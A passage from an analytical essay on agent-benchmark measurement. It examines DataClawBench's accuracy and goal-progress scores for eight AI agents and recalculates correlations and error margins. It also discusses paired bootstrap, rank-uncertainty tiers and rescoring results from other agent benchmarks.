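The accuracy gap between fourth and sixth place is 1.7 points, little more than one task out of 75, so the two agents are practically tied. This supports describing them as "comparable by outcome". Their gap in GPR is 13.7 points, averaged over about 65 failed tasks for each agent.

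The two agents also succeeded on different tasks. Multiplying the published accuracy for each kind of hard task by the number of tasks gives Kimi the equivalent of 10.5 correct answers and Gemini 9.25. Kimi scored 4.5 on the 14 international comparisons, where Gemini scored 0.5, but Gemini led by 5 to 3 on the 13 risk assessments. Without the international comparisons, Gemini's accuracy would have been about 14 per cent and Kimi's about 10. Some of the 13.7 points could therefore reflect which tasks each agent failed.

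Accuracy was also nearly tied on the easy tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus both scored 45.0 per cent and GLM-5 scored 45.8 per cent, a difference of about one task out of 131. DeepSeek's GPR of 16.4 per cent was more than twice GLM-5's 7.3 per cent. DeepSeek's published divergence of +3 depends on ranking it below Qwen despite their equal scores, but the difference in progress would be the same however that tie was broken.

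On medium tasks, no agent's accuracy and GPR ranks differ by more than two places. When Zhang and colleagues combine all the tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus is fourth on accuracy and fifth on GPR, DeepSeek-V3.2 is the reverse, and the other six agents rank the same on both.

GPR and accuracy also respond differently to difficulty. Average accuracy over the eight agents falls from 50.9 per cent on easy tasks to 37.7 on medium and 17.5 on hard ones, while average GPR rises from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent and then falls to 25.1. This is partly because of how milestones are counted. In the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the last milestone is the final answer. If this holds for all tasks, a failed run can reach at most one of two milestones on a short task, but seven of eight on a long one. Easy tasks also leave little room to fail late, since most of the work is finding the right record.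 A GPR of 20 per cent therefore means something different on easy and hard tasks, so comparisons are safer within one difficulty level.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception to this pattern. Its GPR stays between 42.9 and 45.6 per cent at every level, and on easy tasks it is two and a half times the next-highest agent's.

### Four exploration profiles

Zhang and colleagues sort the agents into four groups by plotting GPR against TPE. The table also lists the average number of requests per task, which they use to explain the groups. All figures combine the three difficulty levels.

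| Agent | Profile | Accuracy (%) | GPR (%) | TPE | Requests, correct tasks | Requests, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Decisive solver | 63.4 | 45.1 | 0.59 | 12.5 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Persistent but late | 45.8 | 33.6 | 0.41 | 19.7 | 41.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Persistent but late | 41.3 | 33.2 | 0.37 | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Wasteful trial and error | 37.7 | 21.7 | 0.37 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
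| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Wasteful trial and error | 34.1 | 24.7 | 0.34 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5 | Disengaged | 33.3 | 19.5 | 0.52 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Disengaged | 26.3 | 19.2 | 0.57 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Disengaged | 23.4 | 18.5 | 0.75 | 9.9 | 11.8 |

The request counts may explain why Gemini and Kimi have similar accuracy on hard tasks but very different progress. Gemini made more than twice as many requests on the tasks it failed as on those it solved. It apparently kept searching when it was stuck, and found some intermediate results without finishing the task. Kimi made about 16 requests whether it succeeded or failed.

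However, more searching doesn't always bring more progress. MiniMax and Qwen made almost the same number of requests on failed tasks and have identical TPE, but MiniMax reached 33.2 per cent of its milestones and Qwen 21.7 per cent. Only GPR distinguishes the "persistent" agent from the "wasteful" one in this pair. Claude reached more milestones than either, with just over half as many requests.

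Zhang and colleagues also compare progress per request. On failed tasks, Claude gained about 2.4 percentage points of GPR per request and Gemini 0.8. This ratio has the same weakness as TPE. GPT-5.4 has the lowest GPR of all the models but comes second on this ratio, with 1.6 points per request, because it made so few requests.

The high TPE of the "disengaged" agents is partly a result of their short runs. An agent that stops after 12 steps can't reach a milestone at step 30. Calling these agents "disengaged" also implies an explanation that the scores can't confirm. GPT-5.4 ran without extended thinking, which may account for its short runs. But that can't fully explain the group's behavior, since Kimi ran with thinking on and wrote just as little, about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 12,400 for MiniMax.

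Whether a persistent agent is worth using may depend on its price. Zhang and colleagues put the average cost per task at $2.09 for Gemini and $0.12 for MiniMax, even though the two have nearly the same GPR and belong to the same profile. Claude cost $2.96.

### Where runs break

A failed run's breakpoint is the earliest milestone in the reference solution that the run misses. Most breakpoints are at the first milestone. On easy tasks, most agents miss the first milestone in more than 80 per cent of their failed runs, and GPT-5.4 misses it in 95.0 per cent. On medium and hard tasks, many agents still miss it in more than half of their failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to miss it.

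An early breakpoint doesn't always mean low progress, since a run can still reach later milestones that don't depend on the missed one.

To find out what makes the tasks hard, Zhang and colleagues reran 30 tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus had failed, this time in easier conditions. When they removed the noise and the irrelevant sources, Qwen scored 20 per cent on the easy tasks and 33.3 per cent on the medium ones, but still 0 on the hard ones. When they also provided a full description of the tables, the scores rose to 40, 45 and 20 per cent respectively. GLM-5 showed the same general pattern when they repeated the experiment.

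Clean data was therefore not enough for the hard tasks, and most remained unsolved even with a full description of the tables. The sample is small, and the improvements are probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers selected only tasks that Qwen had already failed, so its starting score was zero, but it might have solved a few by luck on a second attempt in the original noisy conditions.

### How runs end

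Failed runs also differ in what the agent does at the end. Zhang and colleagues classified the operation at each breakpoint and the way the run finished. For each row, the table gives the percentage of failed runs that ended in each way.

| Operation at the breakpoint | Wrong answer | Gave up | Silent stop | Timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one attribute of a company or other entity | 37.2 | 45.7 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
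| Counting or summing over a group | 69.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Calculating a median, ratio or other statistic | 56.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Finding and counting policies | 66.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Comparing values or deciding yes or no | 63.1 | 15.5 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| Ranking or selecting items | 56.9 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

"Wrong answer" means the agent submitted an answer as if it had solved the task. "Gave up" means the agent said it could not find the evidence. "Silent stop" means the run ended without a usable reply.

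Simple look-ups are the only tasks where giving up is the most common ending. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback an agent gets. A search for a company that isn't in the table returns nothing, so the agent can see that something is missing. But a count over the wrong rows still returns a number, with no sign that it is wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the table combines the agents' results. If the agents that give up most readily also fail at look-ups most often, part of the contrast would come from differences between agents rather than from the operation. Comparing how a single agent's runs end would settle this.

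An analyst who reads "no relevant data found" knows that the work still needs doing, but might put a wrong total straight into a report. The two runs still get the same accuracy and GPR scores if they reached the same milestones.

Harder tasks involve more of the operations that tend to produce wrong answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, look-ups account for 56 per cent of failures on easy tasks but only 5 per cent on hard ones. Finding and counting policies accounts for 47 per cent of its hard-task failures, and other counts and sums account for another 30 per cent.

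### A wrong policy count

One of Claude's failed runs on a hard task shows what the breakpoint can and can't reveal. In this task, a consulting firm rates Chinese provinces as locations for pharmaceutical manufacturing. It uses four indicators:

- the province's share of the country's pharmaceutical companies (30 per cent of the total score)
- research spending as a share of revenue (30 per cent)
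- the province's share of the country's pharmaceutical policies (20 per cent)
- the share of research staff (20 per cent).

The agent has to rescale each indicator so that the lowest province gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then calculate the weighted total for the top province. The correct answer is 0.92, for Shanghai.

Claude correctly found 449 pharmaceutical companies and 16 provinces with complete data. It then needed the national number of pharmaceutical policies, which is 80. Instead it used 602, the count for all industries, from a row with no industry label. The correct figure was in the same file. Claude divided each province's number of pharmaceutical policies by 602, so every share was about seven and a half times too small. After 18 requests, it answered 0.80, for Jiangsu.

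The run reached five of eight milestones, for a GPR of 62.5 per cent. It missed the national policy count, Shanghai's share of policies and the final score. Zhang and colleagues place the breakpoint at the national policy count and say that mistake changed the winner from Shanghai to Jiangsu.

That explanation can't be right if the agent rescaled the indicators as described. The rescaling formula is

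rescaled value = (province's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Dividing every province's count by 602 instead of 80 shrinks all the values by the same factor, and rescaling them to a 0–1 range cancels that factor. Suppose three provinces have 11, 5 and 2 policies. Their shares of 80 are 0.1375, 0.0625 and 0.025, and their shares of 602 are about 0.018, 0.008 and 0.003. After rescaling, both sets become 1, 0.33 and 0. The wrong total therefore didn't affect the rescaled scores, and Claude would have answered correctly if that had been its only mistake.

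Something else must have gone wrong, possibly in the research-spending data. One province had an absurd average of 19,960 per cent, and Claude switched between means and medians before choosing. The run reached the milestone for Shanghai's research spending, but no milestone covers research spending in Jiangsu or any other province, so an error there could change the winner without appearing in the milestone record.

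The breakpoint correctly marks the first missed milestone. Someone repairing the agent would want to fix that error, but doing so would not have produced the right answer. The GPR of 62.5 per cent still distinguishes this run from one that found nothing, because GPR doesn't depend on which mistake was decisive.

### A lost minus sign

Another Claude run failed at the last milestone. The medium-difficulty task was to calculate the difference between the median operating profit in a property developer's industry and that in a securities firm's industry.

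Claude identified both industries despite the anonymized company names. It then found the two medians, which the database stores in different units, and converted them correctly:

- real estate: 1,303.68786 × 100,000 yuan = 130,368,786 yuan
- finance: 101.0930425 × 10,000,000 yuan = 1,010,930,425 yuan.

The reference answer is the first minus the second, or −880,561,639. Claude took the absolute value and answered 880,561,639. It had reached four of five milestones in 14 requests, so its GPR was 80 per cent and its accuracy was zero.

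The question doesn't specify a subtraction, and in everyday language the difference between two amounts is often just the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the question as clearly defining a signed quantity, and so count Claude's answer as a mistake. Many readers would accept the answer, particularly if it also named the industry with the higher profit.

GPR is useful here because it partly makes up for a strict answer key. With a GPR of 80 per cent, a reviewer would know to check the last step of the failures first and could then decide whether the agent or the question was at fault.

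### Five agents on one task

Zhang and colleagues' last case compares how different agents handled the same medium-difficulty task. The agent must find the food and drink company with the most Chinese invention patents, identify its province, and then decide which of two development strategies scores higher there. The "brand upgrade" score depends on profit margins and market values, and the "industrial chain extension" score depends on the number, revenue and variety of companies.

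The company is in Beijing and has 644 patents. Industrial chain extension scores 83.1 and brand upgrade 25.0, so the first is the correct answer. Four of the eight agents got it right. They describe five runs:

| Agent | Requests | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | Found the company the first time it sorted the patent counts, then calculated both scores | Correct |
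| MiniMax M2.7 | 42 | Searched all the company files over 41 turns without writing any text, then calculated both scores | Correct |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | Chose a wine company in Hubei with 324 patents, struggled with its data and reported that it found nothing relevant | Failed |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56 | Added up patents by province instead of by company, chose Shanghai and reported that it found nothing relevant | Failed |
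| Kimi-K2.5 | 4 | Listed the files, looked at the layout of some tables and returned an empty reply | Failed |

The question has only two possible answers, so an agent that guessed would be right half the time, and four successes out of eight would prove little on their own. The records show that Claude and MiniMax did find the company and calculate the scores. MiniMax's run also fits its "persistent but late" profile, although it doesn't count toward MiniMax's GPR and TPE because the answer was correct.

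The three failures have different causes and suggest different repairs. DeepSeek picked the wrong company and spent most of its 83 requests dealing with the consequences. Qwen misread the question, so better searching would not have helped. Kimi's empty reply could reflect a decision to stop or a technical problem between the model and the scaffold. If the problem was technical, "disengaged" would be the wrong description.

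GPR probably doesn't distinguish these failures. Kimi reached no milestones. DeepSeek and Qwen made 83 and 56 requests respectively, but both missed the company that the later milestones depend on, so their progress was probably close to zero as well. Only the request counts, the way each run ended and the records of what each agent did show how the failures differ.

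## How much of the DataClawBench divergence survives recalculation

Zhang and colleagues published DataClawBench's scores and rank differences, but no correlations or margins of error. The correlations, error estimates and adjusted scores below are new calculations from their tables. They depend on rounded figures and, in places, on assumptions about results for individual tasks.

### Agreement at each difficulty level

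| Tasks | Number of tasks | Σd² | Spearman correlation, accuracy and GPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 131 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 286 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 75 | 44 | 0.48 |
| All | 492 | 2 | 0.98 |

The figure for easy tasks uses the published ranks. If Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, which tied on accuracy, share fifth and sixth place, the correlation is 0.79.

On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5 each move four places, which accounts for 32 of the 44 in the Σd² column. Among the other six agents, the correlation is 0.83. Hard tasks are only 15 per cent of the benchmark, so the disagreement on them barely affects the overall ranking.

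### How precise the hard-task accuracies are

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent tasks is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 13 per cent on 75 tasks has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points if each task is scored as simply right or wrong. Partial credit makes the true error somewhat smaller. The agents ranked fourth to seventh scored between 12.0 and 14.0 per cent, a spread of 1.5 tasks, or about half a standard error.

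Kimi leads Gemini by 1.7 points. If the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of that difference is 5.5 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a 9-point lead for Gemini to a 12.5-point lead for Kimi. Even if the published accuracies were exactly right, a new set of 75 hard tasks would reverse their order nearly 40 per cent of the time. A 1.7-point gap would need about 3,000 such tasks to reach the usual threshold for significance.

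Small benchmarks often have this problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the standard error is 4 points. The difference between two such models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores that both were tested on the same problems.

Gemini and Kimi are therefore tied only in the sense that the data don't show which is more accurate. The interval is wide enough that either could have a sizeable lead.

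The rest of the hard-task accuracy ranking is barely more reliable. The seven agents below Claude Opus 4.6 span 10.4 points, from 19.3 to 8.9 per cent. Seven agents with identical ability and independent results would span 10.7 points on average by chance. Results on shared tasks are probably correlated, which would reduce the expected spread, but with a moderate correlation of 0.3 it would still be about 9 points. The agents almost certainly differ in ability, but 75 tasks with so few successes are not enough to rank them.

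This makes the correlation of 0.48 fragile too. The four agents between 12.0 and 14.0 per cent could be ranked in any of 24 orders, which give correlations with GPR from 0.33 to 0.79 when the other agents' ranks stay fixed. If the four share the average of their ranks, the correlation is 0.60.

### Whether the progress gap is real

Gemini's lead over Kimi in GPR is much larger, at 13.7 points. The standard error of that lead depends on how much progress varies between failed runs, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. If the standard deviation is 30 points for both agents, the standard error is 5.3 points and the lead is 2.6 times as large. In the least favourable case, where every failed run reaches either all its milestones or none, the standard error is 7.1 points and the lead is 1.9 times as large. So the lead is probably larger than chance would produce.

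Gemini and Kimi stand out because their ranks diverge the most. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem with models that top leaderboards. Sorting noisy scores selects for luck as well as ability, so the top score tends to be too high. The largest divergence in a table is likely to be exaggerated for the same reason.

Eight agents form 28 pairs. Under Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, the pair with the strongest evidence would need a gap of about 3.1 standard errors. The gap between Gemini and Kimi is 2.6 standard errors, so it would fall short. A researcher who had chosen this pair in advance would not need the correction.

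The other difficulty levels give better evidence because they use different tasks. Gemini also leads Kimi in GPR by 7.7 points on easy tasks and 16.4 points on medium ones. With the same assumed standard deviation, the medium gap is more than five standard errors. Gemini's greater progress on hard tasks is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

But Gemini was also much more accurate on the 417 easy and medium tasks, scoring 51.8 per cent to Kimi's 28.4 per cent. A simpler explanation is that Gemini may just be the stronger agent rather than a fundamentally different one, with too few successes on the hard tasks for its advantage to show in accuracy.

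The full rankings support this explanation. The eight agents' accuracy ranking on the easy and medium tasks has a rank correlation of 0.98 with their GPR ranking on hard tasks, but only 0.55 with their accuracy ranking on hard tasks. In this dataset, progress on failed hard tasks is therefore a better guide to an agent's general strength than accuracy on hard tasks. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because several neighbouring agents are within about two points of each other on GPR.

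Kimi may still have a real advantage in the international comparisons, which account for its lead on the hard tasks. It also beat Gemini on the medium-difficulty comparisons, 22.7 to 14.0 per cent. Over all 39 comparisons, the difference is a little under two standard errors.

### The bias from scoring only failed runs

GPR also has a problem that more tasks would not fix. When an agent solves a task, that task drops out of the agent's average. If the agent would otherwise have made good progress on that task, solving it lowers its GPR.

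Suppose agent P fails ten tasks, with 80 per cent progress on five of them and 20 per cent on the other five. Its GPR is 50 per cent. Agent Q solves the first five tasks and matches P on the rest. Q is better, but its GPR is 20 per cent.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | GPR (%) | Progress over all ten tasks (%) | Progress on tasks both failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Q | 50 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

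The two agents behave identically on every task they both fail, so their failed-run progress differs only because they fail different sets of tasks. In the chain model, by contrast, an agent's failed-run progress rose because it had started failing later.

Some of this bias could come from the mix of difficulty levels. Easy tasks make up about 16 per cent of Gemini's failures and 27 per cent of GPT-5.4's. If we reweight every agent's GPR to the benchmark's mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, the overall order of the eight agents stays the same, although the last three are within a third of a point of each other. This correction doesn't account for differences between tasks of the same level.

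We can roughly limit the bias for Gemini and Kimi on hard tasks. Together they earned the equivalent of about 20 correct answers, so there are at least 55 of the 75 tasks that both agents failed. The bias is greatest if they never solved the same task, Gemini nearly finished every task that Kimi solved, and Kimi reached no milestones on the tasks that Gemini solved. If "nearly finished" means seven of eight milestones, both agents would have a GPR of about 17.5 per cent on the tasks they both failed, so the gap could disappear, but only in this extreme case.

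Much of the divergence survives in a milder case. Suppose Gemini's progress on the tasks that Kimi solved was twice its average, and Kimi's progress on the tasks that Gemini solved was average. Gemini would then lead by about 8 points on the tasks that both failed.

### Giving solved tasks full progress

A simple correction is to count every solved task as fully complete and average over all tasks:

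adjusted progress = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × GPR

This reverses the formula for failed-run progress in the chain model. Agent Q's adjusted progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for agent P, which puts the better agent first. The hard-task results are as follows:

| Agent | Adjusted progress (%) | Rank by adjusted progress | Rank by GPR | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
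| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40.8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 36.3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Gemini moves from second to third and Kimi stays last. The correlation with accuracy rises from 0.48 to 0.64, and also from 0.76 to 0.90 on easy tasks and from 0.90 to 0.98 on medium ones. Over the whole benchmark, adjusted progress and accuracy rank all eight agents in the same order.

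Part of this increase is automatic, because adjusted progress includes accuracy. Two agents with the same GPR will always rank in the same order on accuracy and adjusted progress. The higher correlations therefore don't prove that GPR's bias caused the original disagreement.

The gap between Gemini and Kimi is still 10.6 points. But Kimi's last place looks much less meaningful, because it is only 3.2 points behind GLM-5 in fifth. On hard tasks, Kimi's results look like those of the other weaker agents, with slightly more correct answers and slightly less progress on the tasks it doesn't answer correctly.

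The formula counts every milestone as reached when the answer is correct, so an agent that guessed correctly, or found a valid route that skipped a milestone, would get too much credit.

The formula also doesn't account for partial credit in DataClawBench's accuracy scores. If an agent earns half a mark on a task, the formula counts half the task as solved and applies the agent's average progress to the other half.

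The accuracy figures for each kind of task allow a partial check. On the hard tasks, Gemini's marks could include at most eight fully correct answers and Kimi's at most ten. If every agent had its maximum number of fully correct answers, Gemini would still be third and Kimi last, while DeepSeek-V3.2 would narrowly overtake GLM-5. If no answer were fully correct, adjusted progress would equal GPR, and Gemini would be second. Kimi could move out of last place if GPT-5.4 earned a much larger share of its marks from partly correct answers than Kimi did.

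### Tasks with few milestones

Progress is a coarse measure on short tasks. If a task has two milestones and the second is the answer, a failed run normally scores either 0 or 50 per cent. On a task with eight milestones, scores rise in steps of 12.5 points.

On easy tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 leads GLM-5 in GPR by 16.4 to 7.3 per cent. If every easy task had two milestones, those scores would mean that DeepSeek reached the first milestone in about 24 of its 72 failed runs, and GLM-5 in about 10 of 71. The 9.1-point gap would then reflect a difference of about 14 runs, with a standard error of 3.5 points. That is still fairly good evidence of a difference, although the pair attracts attention because its divergence is unusually large, which weakens that evidence somewhat.

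In this example, one extra milestone in a single run would raise DeepSeek's GPR by 0.7 points. On hard tasks with eight milestones each, one extra milestone would raise an agent's GPR by only about 0.2 points. A single error by the judge therefore changes GPR more on short tasks.

The averaging method also affects the score. Suppose an agent reaches one of two milestones on one failed task and one of eight on another. Averaging the two progress scores gives 31 per cent, but dividing all milestones reached by all milestones available gives 20 per cent. GPR uses the first method, which weights tasks equally, while the second gives more weight to tasks with more milestones.

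### Results needed for each task

To settle the comparison between Gemini and Kimi, researchers would need each agent's mark and milestones for every hard task, including the tasks it solved. They could then measure progress over all 75 tasks without assuming that a correct answer implies full progress, and compare the two agents directly on the tasks both failed.

Repeated runs would help separate differences between tasks from luck within a task. The published costs cover only one run per task. At the average cost per task, five more runs of each hard task would cost about $900 for Gemini and Kimi together, though hard tasks probably cost more than average.

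It is unclear how much repeating the runs would help. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that randomness in the models' answers typically caused more than twice as much error as the choice of questions. That ratio may be different for long data-analysis runs, and repeating them can't remove the error that comes from having only 75 hard tasks.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

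The error estimates above treat the two agents' results as independent because only averages are available. With results for each task, researchers can subtract one agent's score from the other's task by task. The standard error of the average difference is then

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) / n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two agents' scores and r is the correlation between them. If both agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, r is positive and the error shrinks, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also explains. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the accuracy gap between Gemini and Kimi would fall from 5.5 to 3.9 points. The 1.7-point gap would still be far too small to rank them.

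For this reason, separate error bars for each agent are not enough. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that a paired test can reliably order two systems even when their individual confidence intervals overlap substantially. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

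A paired bootstrap extends this approach to ranks. For the hard tasks, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 75 tasks at random from the 75 hard tasks, allowing repeats. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use the same draw for all eight agents, and recalculate their accuracy, progress, ranks and rank divergence.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of each result.

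*What Comes Next?* (2026) applied the method to 32 systems that generate story continuations. The leading system scored 7.749 and the runner-up 7.730. The leader scored higher than the runner-up in 89 per cent of 20,000 draws, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.011 to 0.050 and so included zero. The leader's rank interval was first to second, and the runner-up's was first to fourth.

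If each task has several runs, the bootstrap should also resample the runs within each task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) did this for programming problems and could separate only 3 of 15 neighbouring pairs of models.

The ordinary bootstrap can mislead when agents are nearly tied, because it treats chance gaps in the original sample as real. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. The smaller draws are noisier, so small gaps affect the order less. Under their default rule, each draw from 75 hard tasks would contain 48. However, their mathematical guarantee applies as the number of tasks becomes very large, far beyond 75.

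Comparing progress on failed runs also requires a common set of tasks. For two agents, the natural choice is every task both failed, which removes the advantage P had over Q. With more agents, the set can become very small. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the equivalent of 34 correct answers on the 75 hard tasks, so including it would remove many of those tasks. The remaining tasks are also the hardest, and the set may change whenever an agent is added. Averaging measured progress over all tasks avoids these problems, provided the judge also scores milestones in successful runs.

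### Groups instead of ranks

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use paired tests to give each model a range of possible ranks. In a field of eight, a model that is significantly worse than one other and significantly better than two could rank anywhere from second to sixth. They use Holm's correction to account for the number of comparisons. They also suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and testing whether a difference exceeds it, so that a very large test doesn't separate models over trivial gaps.

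In a rough version of this method, without pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 is significantly more accurate than each of the other seven agents on DataClawBench's hard tasks. No other pair differs significantly, even before the correction. The largest remaining gap, between MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, is 10.4 points, which is less than two standard errors. Claude therefore ranks first, and each of the others could be anywhere from second to eighth.

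Xu and colleagues form groups slightly differently. They go down the leaderboard and add models to a group as long as all the rank ranges in it share at least one position. On the hard-task ranges above, this also gives two groups, one with only Claude and one with the other seven agents.

The ranges also depend on what the results are meant to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but several models' ranges overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The hard tasks of DataClawBench come from only five categories, and Gemini and Kimi do well in different ones. Their results are therefore even weaker evidence of which agent would do better on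 a new kind of analysis than of which would do better on more tasks of the same kinds.

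## What happens to rankings when existing runs are rescored

Across all of DataClawBench, accuracy and progress rank the eight agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Researchers can test whether this holds on other benchmarks without rerunning any agents. They take the recorded result of every check in finished runs and change only the rule that combines those results into a score. Because the agents, the tasks and the agents' actions stay the same, any change in the ranking comes from the rule.

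Every run counts under every rule, which avoids GPR's problem of averaging each agent over a different set of failed tasks. But because the rules score the same runs, an agent that happened to do well in them will look good on both a strict score and a lenient one. Close agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that either ranking would be similar in new runs.

### All-pass scores and partial credit

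*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) brings together 923,158 results from 30 agent benchmarks. It uses three rules to rescore three benchmarks that have several checks per task: HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), τ²-bench (customer service) and TheAgentCompany (office work). All-pass scoring counts a run as a success only if it passes every check. Partial credit is the share of checks passed. The third rule counts a run as a success if it passes at least half its checks.

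These checks apply to a finished run, and many concern separate parts of the result rather than steps toward it, so they are not quite milestones. Partial credit is still close to a progress score averaged over all runs.

| Benchmark | Agents | Checks per task (average) | All-pass | Partial credit | At least half | Rank correlation, all-pass and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 60 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.975 |
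| τ²-bench | 7 | 1.5 | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 3.1 | 0.151 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.986 |

The scores change a lot on HarveyAI-Lab, where each task has between 23 and 194 checks. An agent that passed each check independently 95 per cent of the time would pass every check on about 5 per cent of 60-check tasks. Only 0.17 per cent of the runs succeeded, while 8.2 per cent failed despite passing at least 80 per cent of their checks.

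The correlation of 0.975 is limited evidence that the two scores rank agents alike. Each of the five agents attempted each of the 1,000 tasks at most once, so a success rate of 0.17 per cent means fewer than ten successes in total. A ranking based on so few successes could easily change with another set of runs. The agents also differed widely in ability, from GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes them easier to order. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 means that two tied on one score and none changed places. If two adjacent agents had swapped places instead, the correlation would have been 0.9.

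On τ²-bench, partial credit adds little information because most tasks have only one or two checks. About 18.5 per cent of runs passed at least half their checks but not all. If each of these runs passed exactly half, partial credit would be 0.800 + 0.185/2 = 0.8925, almost exactly the published figure. The seven agents rank the same under partial credit as under all-or-nothing scoring.

TheAgentCompany gives the best evidence of the three because it has 18 agents and enough successes to rank most of them. Its correlation of 0.986 shows that the overall order is stable, but is still consistent with seven pairs of neighbours changing places. The two rules could therefore rank similar agents differently.

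Krsteski and colleagues warn that these correlations describe the observed runs and do not estimate how scoring rules affect rankings in general. They compare rankings only between all-pass scoring and partial credit, and do not report a correlation for the 50 per cent threshold.

The stable order is what the chain model predicts when each agent is about equally reliable throughout a task.

### Agents too close to rank

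A change of order means little if the agents were already practically tied. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, therefore divide agents into tiers that a benchmark can distinguish statistically. They work down the ranking from the top agent, adding each agent to the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier.

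The significance test repeatedly shuffles the agents' names within each task to measure how large the gaps become by chance. It covers all pairs of agents at once and limits the chance of any false split to 5 per cent. Two agents in different tiers may still be too close to separate, because each agent is compared with the leader of a tier, not with its immediate neighbour.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, the top ten agents form a single tier. They are within 3.6 percentage points of one another, and neighbours differ by at most 1.4 points. The test can reliably detect a gap of about 6.3 points. None of the 45 pairs differs significantly. The single tier is a borderline result, because 59 per cent of random resamples of the tasks gave two tiers.

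Even together, the top ten agents solve only 91 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, so some tasks are still difficult. In September 2024 the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

Dong and colleagues also rescored SWE-bench Verified with a stricter set of tests. These rejected 17.7 per cent of the median agent's accepted solutions, and the share ranged from 10.8 to 23.2 per cent among the top 30 agents. Under the stricter tests, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores changed places, about as many as when the researchers deleted the same share of each agent's successes at random.

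This random deletion is a useful control for any rescoring experiment. It shows that the new order of neighbouring agents is not evidence that the stricter tests measure a different ability. The stricter tests did have a larger effect on the tiers, as the top tier, made up of agents considered level with the leader, shrank from 23 of the 30 agents to five.

### Credit for unfinished work and for better results

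Partial credit is usually given for getting part of the way to a fixed target. On tasks that measure a quantity, such as a program's speed, a benchmark can also give extra credit for exceeding the target. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of credit on the same runs.

The target is a reference result, such as that of the median human contestant. A lower baseline marks the point where credit begins. For a run with result J, the graded score is

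score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A run at the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. An invalid run scores 0.

Suppose the baseline is 1,000 points and the reference is 2,000. Four runs would score as follows:

| Result | Pass or fail | Credit below the reference only | Credit above the reference only | Credit both below and above |
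|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Credit below the reference separates agents by how much they achieve on the tasks they fail. Credit above it separates agents that both pass.

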